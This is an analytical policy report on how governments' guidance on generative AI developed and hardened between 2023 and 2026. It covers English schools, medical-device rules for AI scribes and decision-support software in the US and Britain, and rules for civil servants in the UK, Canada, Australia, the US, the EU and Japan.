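The House of Commons Education Committee opened hearings on AI in education in July 2026. Witnesses listed for its 8 September session included researchers from University College London and Oxford, an official of the teachers' union NASUWT, a director at the National Institute of Teaching, exam boards and the exams regulator (Education Committee, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, 2026). According to Jordan (2026), in *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance*, experts at the hearing called the department's guidance "quite laissez-faire" and told MPs that school leaders and teachers wanted "much clearer rules of the road". They also doubted that AI would reduce teachers' workload for long.

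Nine months earlier, Bailey had described the same advice as "clear guidance" in an answer for the Department for Education. Both descriptions are defensible, because the guidance is fairly clear about data protection and safeguarding, which the law already covered, while the witnesses were asking about teaching and learning, where the law gave no answer. Their evidence is informed opinion, not a survey, so it cannot show how many schools share their view.

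Others soon demanded more. Helen Hayes, the committee's chair, said schools urgently needed an AI framework, according to the headline of Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026). A report covered in Lucas's *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (2026) called for a rapid response unit in the department and for Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, to downgrade schools with weak AI strategies.

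The government responded by promising further documents, some stronger than the existing ones. Shortly before the hearing, it had awarded a consultancy a £300,000 contract to write national standards for how teachers use AI (Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026)). On 3 November, the education minister Paul Waugh said a code of practice for educational technology was being prepared (Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026)).

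Details of the certification scheme came a week later. The department would run the scheme, which would assess whether products, including filtering tools and the systems schools use to manage their records, meet safety requirements. Lucas (2026) reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers volunteer. The proposal followed a report from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, that found recurring gaps in compliance. It is a clear change of position, because the government had rejected amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill through which campaigners sought legal standards for classroom technology. At that time it offered only to "consider consulting" on certifying generative AI tools, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards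 as classroom tech expands unchecked*.

None of this yet covers what teachers should do in lessons. On 17 November Waugh appeared to go much further than the written guidance, in a Tes story headlined *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*. A minister's remark does not change the guidance, which still allows schools to use chatbots under safeguards, but a head teacher who had read both might reasonably ask which was government policy.

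### Universities

Universities usually have more freedom than schools to set their own rules, and in Britain they largely wrote their own guidance. In July 2023 the Russell Group, an association of 24 research universities, published joint principles that supported teaching students to use generative AI and left the details to each university. Dr Gemma Dale and Dr Michael Drummond told the Commons committee in written evidence (AIE0076) that the technology had spread so fast that the sector was "largely unprepared". They warned that without better evidence or detailed guidance, universities risked responding in fragmented and inconsistent ways.

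Australia's higher education regulator took a firmer approach in 2024, asking every provider for a plan to protect the integrity of its degrees against generative AI. Because universities need its registration to operate, the regulator could get their attention without specifying what the plans should contain. Parrillo's account of pre-approval predicts this kind of response. No school supplier in England has yet been in the same position.

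### Who runs the schools

Australian state governments run their schools' computer networks, so they could ban chatbots within weeks, while the national framework took most of a year. England's Department for Education could not have done the same, because most secondary schools in England are academies, which are state-funded but independent of local councils, and they buy their own software. The department wrote standards for suppliers as a way to influence thousands of separate purchases.

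Central control is a better guide to how fast a government can act than to how strict it will be. China has strong central control and strict rules for young children, but Australian states used their control first to ban chatbots and later to provide them. Japan's ministry sets a national curriculum but left most decisions on AI to schools and local boards.

Inspection has made less difference so far than one might expect, given that Ofsted visits every state school in England and could easily ask each one for its AI policy. In 2025, Ofsted said that inspectors would not assess AI as a separate subject, although they could consider its effects on pupils. The department also commissioned Ofsted's *Insights from early adopters of artificial intelligence in schools*, a study of schools and colleges that had adopted AI early. Ofsted noted that there was no conclusive evidence of AI's benefits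 and limitations, and no clear guidance on how to measure its effect on education. Inspectors would find it hard to grade a school's AI strategy fairly without knowing what a good one achieves, which is a strong argument against the September proposal to downgrade schools.

In England, existing safeguarding law made it easier for ministers to deal with harmful content than with homework. The government already revised its statutory child-protection guidance regularly, so ministers could add generative AI to a duty schools knew well without passing a new act. There was no comparable statutory document for homework.

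The government can create a stronger duty when it wants one. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Ministers to change mobile phones in schools guidance…again* that the government recently made its guidance on mobile phones in schools statutory, and that in November it announced another revision to discourage policies that let pupils keep phones as long as nobody sees or hears them. As in Ohio, politicians were readier to impose a rule on phones than on AI. Ministers knew they wanted phones out of lessons, but they were still funding trials of AI tutors when one of their colleagues said that chatbots did not belong in schools.

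## What became of guidance on generative AI in health care?

A company can sell a chatbot to an English school without asking a regulator first, but software that counts as a medical device often needs a check before sale. Device law in Britain and the United States, which is decades older than ChatGPT, requires the makers of many devices to get official approval or an independent certificate before they sell them.

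Health regulators could therefore control some generative AI without a new statute. They had to decide which products the existing statutes covered, and they published many of those decisions as guidance. A company whose product is covered may face months of testing and paperwork that a competitor with a slightly different product avoids.

### The same scribe with and without a diagnosis

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has been tired and thirsty for months. Scribe A types out the conversation, while Scribe B also suggests that she has type 2 diabetes.

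In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, thinks a tool like scribe A, which only transcribes, would probably fall outside the FDA's oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the device definition, including software for administrative support of a health care facility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

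Scribe B is harder to place. The act also excludes software that supports doctors' decisions, but only if it passes four tests. The agency explains how it reads them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. Scribe B passes if it works from the words of the conversation. It would probably fail if it listened for signs of illness in the patient's voice.
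2. It must work from medical information, which includes the symptoms a patient describes to a doctor. Scribe B passes.
3. It must support the doctor's judgement and not direct it. Scribe B passes if it lists several possible causes of tiredness and thirst, but fails if it names only diabetes.
4. The doctor must be able to review the basis for the suggestion herself. Scribe B has to show where its suggestion comes from, and the decision must not be so urgent that she has no time to think.

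A scribe that lists possible diagnoses and passes all four tests is not a device. One that names only diabetes is a device, because it fails the third test. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has not intended to enforce the device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. Scribe B would be a device if the company sold it to patients instead of doctors, no matter how many diagnoses it listed.

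In Britain, where the law has no such four-part test, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) looks at the product's intended purpose, which it infers from the maker's instructions, labels and advertising. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), scribe B is a device, but scribe A is not, and neither is a scribe that summarises the consultation for the doctor to check. If the doctor is meant to rely on scribe B's suggestion, scribe B belongs in Class IIa, and an independent approved body must certify it. Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, do not need that certificate.

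| What the scribe does | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | Probably not a device | Not a device |
| Summarises it for the doctor to check | Not a device if it passes the four tests | Not a device |
| Lists several possible diagnoses | Not a device if it passes the four tests | Device |
| Names one diagnosis | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one answer is appropriate and the other tests are met | Device |
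| Orders tests without asking the doctor | Device | Device |

The two regulators agree about scribes that only transcribe, but not about those that also list possible diagnoses. An American company could sell doctors the second kind in the United States without involving the FDA, but would probably need a certificate to sell it in Britain.

Under the British approach, two identical products can also have a different legal status depending on how their makers describe them. In one of the MHRA's nine worked examples, a scribe only summarises, but it counts as a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if the sales material suggests otherwise.

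### NHS England changes its advice

British regulators had earlier treated summaries more strictly. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, first published advice on AI scribes for hospitals and surgeries on 27 April 2025 (the series is now on NHS England's page *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025)). According to *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, this advice followed earlier MHRA guidance that treated a scribe as a medical device if it summarised consultations and the summary went into the patient's record.

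In June NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote to tell NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers whose AI scribes did not meet NHS standards, HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reported. He complained that such tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. SSLMCs, a body representing local GPs, told its members that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I status.

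Few suppliers showed any sign of having complied by the autumn. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a search, made in the first half of November 2025, that found 118 scribes on offer to British clinicians. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the search found only six of those on the MHRA's register. Most products came with a data protection statement, but hardly any came with evidence to support it. The search did not measure how widely each product was used, so the nine could have had much of the market. Some suppliers may also have registered without advertising it. Still, a doctor who wanted to obey the June letter would have struggled to find out which products it allowed.

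NHS England responded on 16 January 2026 by launching a registry of 19 suppliers of AI notetaking tools and urging NHS organisations to use it. Its *NHS backs AI notetaking* (2026) claimed that the tools could save two or three minutes per consultation. Under the official notice, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, suppliers had to hold Class I status, pass a standard assessment of digital health products and show evidence of benefit to join. More than a hundred firms were thought to be operating in the market, which people called the "Wild West", according to a news summary of the launch hosted by Patient Safety Learning.

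The registry gave the 2025 advice much more force, because a supplier that ignored it would be missing from the list hospitals consulted. But the advice was not law. Suppliers certify themselves, NHS England checks only whether their paperwork is complete, and each hospital or surgery has to judge the product for itself.

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published the guidance that puts summarising scribes outside medical device law, and NHS England revised its own advice the same day, dropping the central requirement. The third version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* expects suppliers to register with the MHRA only "as applicable". NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* remained in place and listed 30 suppliers in October.

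Whether the MHRA changed its position is disputed. The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks it did not, and in *AVT* (2026) calls the new guidance a clarification of how existing law applies to scribes. The regulations did stay the same, but that view is hard to reconcile with the earlier MHRA guidance that Burges Salmon describes, because the MHRA now says that a summary a doctor checks and saves to the patient's record is not a device. For a supplier that had registered, the practical answer to whether its product was a device had reversed within about a year.

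The agencies' stated reason was clarity. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said that hospitals, suppliers and clinicians had been asking which products counted as medical devices (HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026)). In a joint letter with NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), he also cited a national commission on AI in health care that had recommended a "risk-proportionate approach". The letter gives hospital boards a long list of things to check, including staff training and whether a software update has turned a scribe into a medical device.

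That last task may be difficult because a language model that summarises can usually also suggest a diagnosis if asked, and a maker can add the feature in an update. The MHRA had explored this problem with the scribe maker Tortus in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test products alongside the regulator. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, the participants examined how new functions and real-world use can change a product's classification.

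### How the FDA loosened its rules without a new law

The American change went further, because it concerned software that suggests diagnoses. The FDA has repeatedly revised this part of its informal software policy, though that policy was Cortez's example of guidance that nobody updated for decades. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists a first draft in 2017, a second in 2019, and final versions in September 2022 and January 2026. All of them interpret the same four tests in the 2016 act.

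The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance was strict. The FDA worried about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and it preferred software that gave doctors a prioritised list of options rather than one answer, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA latest twist on digital health oversight brings big shift* (2023). It treated a program that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a medical device.

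On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the two texts. The new one drops the statement about risk scores, adds the policy of not enforcing the rules where only one answer is appropriate, and lets developers describe their algorithms in less detail. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

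Faruq and Deoras give seven examples of software that benefits from the new policy. One predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, it would need FDA review, because a doctor might not have time to question it. The examples don't cover the wide range of timeframes between 24 hours and the distant future. The FDA also provides no general test for when only one answer is clinically appropriate.

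On the same day the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products, which are supposed to promote health without treating disease. The agency had recently warned Whoop that a wristband estimating blood pressure was a medical device. Under the revised guidance, such a product can avoid regulation if its maker sells it purely for wellness and meets several other conditions. The next day the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on how to evaluate medical software clinically, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

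### Should guidance narrow what counts as a device?

Supporters of the FDA's change have a legal argument. The agency has no authority over software that Congress excluded from the definition of a device, and critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that were not in the act. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes their complaint. If they were right, the new guidance partly restored what Congress intended.

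This argument does not cover the policy on single answers. The FDA still thinks that software naming one diagnosis fails the third test, so in the agency's view Congress did not exclude such software. The FDA is choosing not to enforce the law. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency did not widen its reading of the test instead. The FDA could therefore withdraw the concession as quickly as it made it, which is a risk for any company that builds a business on it.

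Another argument for clear, looser guidance is that it puts cautious firms on the same footing as firms that don't ask the regulator first. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, recall small firms that asked the FDA about a product and learned that it was a device, while big technology companies sold something similar without asking. In Britain, the trade association techUK also welcomed the MHRA's clarity (techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026)).

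Doctors have been less enthusiastic. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that a scribe does more than take notes, because it also selects what to include in a summary. If it leaves out a symptom, the next doctor to read the record may never know about it. The college also objects that responsibility for mistakes will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals, and that similar tools may face different rules because of how companies market them. The MHRA's own example of the two identical scribes supports the objection about marketing.

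Both regulators rely on the doctor to catch errors. She can probably spot a sentence the software made up, but omissions are harder to notice, especially after seeing thirty patients that day. Some errors arise before any text exists. Scribes may compress the recording by discarding sound classified as unnecessary, a problem experts raised in the BMJ's *AI scribes*. The doctors and patient advocates in that article also point out that nobody has trained clinicians to judge how accurate these products are.

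The MHRA gave up less oversight than its critics' tone suggests. Makers of Class I devices never needed an independent certificate, so registration involved little checking in advance. Patients have mainly lost the protection of makers' duty to monitor their devices after sale. The RCGP, the professional body for GPs, had wanted much stricter regulation than Class I. It told the national commission that AI tools in general practice should be at least Class II by default, and it understood the MHRA to have recommended the same.

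The FDA's change seems riskier, because a program that names a diagnosis can now reach doctors without the agency checking how often it is right. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they also ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety here.

Good evidence of harm or safety is still missing. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body announced an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals eight days after the MHRA published its guidance. The inquiry's report is due in summer 2027, and Mills & Reeve expect it to concentrate on products that are not medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians predicts that weak rules now will lead to "a much larger correction" later.

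### No FDA guidance yet on generative AI devices

Companies that want to build generative AI into a regulated device have had little guidance to follow. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive.

In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to consider how generative AI affects the safety and effectiveness of medical devices (FDA, 2024). A year later the committee discussed mental health. Experts at that meeting worried about people who seek support from unregulated chatbots, some of which falsely claim to be therapists.

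After these meetings, on 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper also does not address whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what it describes.

Its ideas are fairly concrete, however. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) explains that the FDA would rank a product's risk by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. Scribe B would rank low on independence if it only offered suggestions, and much higher if it ordered a blood test by itself. The FDA might then examine products somewhat as medical schools examine students, with standard tests followed by trials on real or simulated patients. It is also considering whether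 to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter (2026), *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, supports the two scales but insists that they should not apply to software outside the existing legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

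Many companies avoid the problem by selling administrative tools. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive. A few companies, however, can collect data from real patients without prior authorisation under an FDA pilot programme called TEMPO. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice.

### Advice from the WHO, Australia and Singapore

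In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, its term for generative AI that can take in several types of data, such as text and images. Among more than 40 recommendations, it advised governments to have a regulator assess and approve models meant for health care. The WHO has since revised the guidance but cannot require any country to follow it. Even the United States, which has a powerful medical device regulator, does not review the general-purpose chatbots that many patients consult, because their makers do not sell them as medical products.

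In 2024 the Australian agency that registers doctors, nurses and other health professionals explained how their existing duties apply to AI. For example, a doctor who uses an AI scribe remains responsible for the accuracy of the record, and should tell patients about the recording and get their consent. The guidance creates no new offence, but the boards that register practitioners can discipline them for breaching the underlying codes of conduct.

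Singapore first published guidelines on AI in health care in 2021, for developers and the hospitals that use their products. The guidelines recommend good practice alongside the country's binding rules on medical devices. Singapore, too, followed its guidance with more guidance, publishing version 2.0 in March 2026.

### State laws that bind directly

Some American states have legislated without waiting for the FDA. California's A.B. 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must disclose that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt, as are messages about appointments and bills.

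Nevada and Illinois both passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. Nevada's A.B. 406, which restricts AI counselling in schools, also forbids companies to offer an AI system programmed to provide mental health care, or to claim that their system can provide it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but not to treat patients directly. A company that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to $15,000.

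In Illinois, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI to prepare notes, but it may not talk to clients as a therapist would or make therapeutic decisions on its own. If AI drafts a treatment plan, a licensed professional must review and approve it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

These laws apply whether or not the FDA regards a product as a device. An Illinois therapist who wants to record a session with scribe A needs the client's written consent, even though the FDA would probably not regulate the software. By contrast, NHS England's 2026 data guidance does not require clinicians to get explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care, but they must be open about using it (Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026)).

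Little evidence suggests that the three states copied their rules from guidance. California's governor signed A.B. 3030 in September 2024, two months before the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI. Nevada and Illinois acted before the advisory committee discussed mental health in November 2025. The WHO's guidance is old enough to have influenced all three, but none of the acts cites it. The acts do share with nearly every guidance document on AI in health care the idea that a qualified human should check what the software produces. That idea is too common to trace to any single text, and medical licensing laws had reserved treatment for qualified people long before there was guidance on chatbots.

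## What became of the rules governments wrote for their own staff?

In June 2023 the British government told civil servants not to write policy papers with ChatGPT, because their prompts would reveal plans that ministers had not announced. By early 2026 it was teaching them to draft advice with AI. Its rule on public chatbots had become stricter in the meantime, but departments had begun to provide approved tools that the rule did not cover.

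Guidance for civil servants should be easier to make binding than any other kind, because the government that writes it employs the people it is for. A government can turn its advice on chatbots into an internal directive without a vote in the legislature, and can block chatbot websites on office computers. Such a directive is narrower than a new statute, because a citizen whose file ends up in a chatbot would usually need another law, such as a privacy statute, to sue.

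However, the office that writes the guidance may not manage the civil servants who read it. Britain's central guidance refers them to their own department's policies, which can be blunter. The environment department, Defra, tells its teams to use only approved tools that meet its security standards. A Defra official can more safely ignore a suggestion from the centre of government than an instruction from her own department.

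### Built, bought or public

Weerts analysed documents that American and EU authorities adopted in 2023 and 2024 and sorted their contents by regulatory approach, from direct commands to pilot projects. She also distinguishes three ways officials can come to use a chatbot, because each gives the government different responsibilities.

An official who has to summarise 300 replies to a public consultation might use one of three kinds of tool. Her ministry may have built its own, as the European Commission's translation department did when it based eSummary on an open-source model. This takes money, computing power and expertise, but the ministry keeps control of the data. The ministry may instead buy a tool that a company has adapted to its needs, like Acqbot, which the US Defense Department tested for writing contracts. Its control of the data then depends largely on the terms of the deal.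 Or the official may paste the replies into ChatGPT, which needs no budget but protects confidential information least.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines, which Weerts obtained through a formal access-to-documents request, cover only tools available online. Staff "must never" share personal data or unpublished information with such a tool. They "should always" check its answers for bias and factual errors, and consider whether the answers infringe copyright. They "shall never" copy its output directly into public documents, and "should never" rely on it for critical and time-sensitive work.

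The guidelines are not legally binding, despite this language. The rule on unpublished information binds officials anyway, because it restates an article of the EU's Staff Regulations. The European Parliament's separate guidelines add a rule that staff who make substantial use of generative AI, for example to draft legislation, must label the result "AI-assisted".

Weerts found that the EU institutions were stricter about public chatbots than the American authorities were. She attributes this to greater caution about data security, confidentiality and foreign interference. The EU institutions also wanted to build more tools themselves, while the American authorities concentrated on making tools easier to buy.

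Some US rules on public chatbots were close to the European Commission's, and at least one was stricter. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, told staff not to enter non-public information into public tools, which is close to the Commission's rule. The Commission was stricter than OPM mainly about what staff could do with a chatbot's answers. Kansas barred its officials from using AI output to issue official statements. The Environmental Protection Agency went further than the Commission and barred its employees from using generative AI for official work.

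Weerts also complains that the drafters on both sides concentrated on bias, privacy and confidentiality, and overlooked important principles of administrative law, the law on how public bodies must treat people. One is legal certainty, which requires authorities to act consistently so that people can plan. If two claimants in identical circumstances ask whether they qualify for a benefit, two officials could get different answers from the same chatbot. The British guidance of 2023 warned that chatbots can be inconsistent in this way, but only as a reason to check their answers. The inconsistency may itself wrong the claimants under the principle of legal certainty.

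She makes a similar complaint about transparency. By transparency the drafters mostly meant technical documentation, but a citizen needs to know why an official refused a claim and how to challenge the refusal.

These principles bind officials whether or not a staff note mentions them. Leaving them out may still matter in practice, because an official who has learned to look only for factual errors may not notice that she has treated two people differently. Weerts calls her study exploratory, and it covers only a few early regulators. It leaves out Canada, whose government had based its rules for automated decisions on administrative law well before ChatGPT.

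### Britain's four texts in three years

The UK government published its *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* on 29 June 2023. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) explained in a blog post, *The use of generative AI in government* (2023), that Britain had to prepare for both the benefits and the risks of AI. The guidance encouraged civil servants to be curious and let them use public chatbots with their work email addresses. The main rule in its summary was "Never put sensitive information or personal data into these tools."

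Officials promised to review the guidance after six months and nearly kept to that timetable. The UK government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024) followed in January and was aimed mainly at people planning or building generative AI tools. The government's chief technology officer called it "necessarily incomplete and dynamic". In February 2025 the government replaced it with the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK government, 2025), which also covers other kinds of AI.

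Three months later the government launched the AI Knowledge Hub, a website with guidance, sample prompts and case studies. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in March 2026, said that the hub supersedes the playbook (Parallel Parliament reproduces her answer). But the UK government's *Guidance for AI adoption* presents the hub as a place to find "key guidance like the AI Playbook". Civil servants may therefore not know which text is current, although the hub's ten principles are largely a shorter version of the playbook's.

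The rule on data became firmer and simpler. In 2023, staff had to judge whether information was sensitive or might reveal the government's intentions. Under the playbook, they "must not" enter official information into a public AI application unless the government has published it or cleared it for publication. Staff can apply this test without guessing how much harm a leak would do.

The government also made its rules on disclosure to the public stricter. Public bodies use a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe the algorithms they use in making decisions. The 2024 framework presented the form as a useful option, but the 2025 playbook described it as a requirement for central departments. The framework had also said that chatbots "should" identify themselves to the public. According to the UK government's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services*,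 teams now "must" make sure users understand that a chatbot's answers do not come from a human, and know how to contact one.

The strongest early rule on human review came from existing law. Article 22 of Britain's data protection regulation restricted decisions made solely by machines that had legal or similarly significant effects on people. Both the framework and the playbook therefore allowed AI only to support a human in making such decisions. Parliament has since relaxed the restriction in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards.

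The guidance has not loosened in the same way. The UK government still requires humans to validate "all high-risk decisions influenced by AI", according to the hub's principles as archived in July 2026. On this point, its own staff now seem to face a stricter rule than the one in the statute.

### Canada keeps its advice separate from its orders

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service. HRD's *Framework focuses on 'FASTER' principles* explains that the directive covers automated systems that make or influence administrative decisions. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it and publish the result. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

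The government did not extend this directive to everything an official might do with ChatGPT. In September 2023 its chief information officer sent departments a separate guide, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), with a covering message that called it "preliminary guidance". Anita Anand, then president of the Treasury Board, said the guide would make employees aware that they should not use private or secret information and should be open about using AI.

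If an officer asks a chatbot to summarise an application for a disability benefit and recommend an answer, the directive applies because the software influences a decision about someone's rights. Only the guide applies if she asks it to draft an invitation to a staff meeting.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised its guide since then, but it is still a guide. The *Guide on the use of generative AI* (2024) was a second edition. The Secretariat's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists new sections on institutions' responsibilities and on documentation among the changes. The current text, *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, still says institutions "should" limit these tools to cases where they can manage the risks.

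A one-page summary for staff, the Government of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, is firmer. It tells them never to enter protected information, and warns against processing clients' cases on a public tool. (It also discloses that Copilot helped to edit it.)

The Treasury Board also revised the binding directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to read both the directive and the guide before adopting AI. Since the directive already covered the most serious uses, the government had less reason to make the guide binding.

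### Australia moves the duty from the official to the agency

Australia's interim guidance of 2023 allowed officials to use generative AI only where the risk of harm was low, and required them to disclose its role and question its output, according to iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*. Officials could ask for a generic project plan, for example, but could not use the tool to adapt it to their project.

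A year later the government made some of its rules mandatory. From 1 September 2024, agencies had to name an official accountable for AI and, within six months, publish a statement on how they used it (iTnews, *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*). They also had to report new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, but basic staff training was only strongly recommended (Brookes, *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*). Defence and the intelligence agencies were exempt.

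The second version of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025, added requirements for agencies. Each agency must have an AI strategy, name someone accountable for each use the policy covers, keep an internal register of uses and assess their risks, according to ACS (2025), the professional body for Australian IT workers. A technical standard from July 2025 also separates required steps from recommended ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government’s use of Artificial Intelligence*.

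This is clear hardening, but the new requirements apply mostly to agencies rather than individual officials. The 2023 guidance covered what officials could ask a chatbot, while the mandatory policy mostly covers what their agencies must publish, record and assess. Security rules and each agency's own instructions govern what officials type. Some of the new duties also resemble guidance mandates, since an agency can satisfy a requirement to have a strategy with a very thin one. Risk assessments should change more, provided somebody is willing to stop a project that does badly.

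### The United States changes direction

American agencies at first took conflicting approaches. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency barred its staff from using generative AI while the Defense Department was testing a generative AI tool called Acqbot. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed that October, was partly meant to make agencies' practices consistent. It discouraged general bans and encouraged agencies to give staff access to secure tools for low-risk experiments. The Office of Personnel Management later issued guidance for federal workers.

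The White House budget office added binding rules in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. These covered AI that could affect people's safety or rights, whether or not it was generative. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation. The agency could not use the system unless the benefits significantly outweighed the risks. If the system contributed to a decision against someone, the agency generally had to notify that person.

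President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told the budget office to revise the memorandum. Its replacement, M-25-21, came out that April with a title beginning "Accelerating Federal Use of AI". It merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies until April 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards to it. Agencies still had to assess impacts, test systems before use, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. But the new memorandum dropped the duty to notify people of adverse decisions and the specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination.

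The change loosened the rules without making them voluntary. M-25-21 still contains many instructions that agencies "must" follow, including a new requirement that each agency write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI within 270 days. Because each agency writes its own policy, staff at two agencies can have quite different rules about the same chatbot. In December 2025, a memorandum on purchasing, M-26-04, required agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in contracts for language models.

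### Japan starts with procurement

Japan's ministries agreed in 2023 that staff should not, as a rule, put confidential information into public services such as ChatGPT. In May 2025 the government adopted the Digital Agency's guideline on buying and using generative AI. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and officials use checklists to judge a project's risk and decide what to require from suppliers. An expert board advises on high-risk projects.

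The Japanese guideline fits Weerts's second scenario, in which the government buys a tool. A ministry that has negotiated where its data will go can let staff do things that would be reckless on a public website. Japan has little binding AI law for companies, but the guideline still gives its ministries detailed instructions.

### How "should" and "must" changed

The table compares the rules in the four countries with the longest series of documents. Words in quotation marks come from the texts.

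| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | 2023: "never" put sensitive or personal data into public tools. 2025: "must not" enter official information there unless it is published or cleared. | Staff summary: "never" enter protected information. | 2023: low-risk, generic requests only. Since 2024: mainly a matter for security rules outside the AI policy. | OPM: "do not" enter non-public information into public tools. 2025: agencies must also write their own policies. |
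| Human review | 2023: outputs "need to be checked". 2026: humans "must" validate high-risk decisions. | Directive: a human "must" make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. | 2023: staff question the output. 2025: agencies must also assess the risks of uses the policy covers. | OPM: "review" all AI-generated material. 2024 and 2025: agencies must provide human oversight of the most serious uses. |
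| Disclosure | 2023: staff "should" cite the tool in a footnote. 2026 draft: they "must" tell people they used AI. | Guide: be open about using AI. Directive: departments must notify people about automated decisions. | 2023: staff disclose AI's role. 2024: agencies "must" publish a statement. | 2024: agencies must notify people of certain adverse decisions. 2025: duty dropped. |
| Approved tools | 2023: public chatbots allowed within limits. 2026 draft: "use systems provided by your department". | Staff follow their department's guidance. | Agencies decide. The government is developing a shared tool. | 2023: agencies disagreed. 2025: each agency sets its own terms. |

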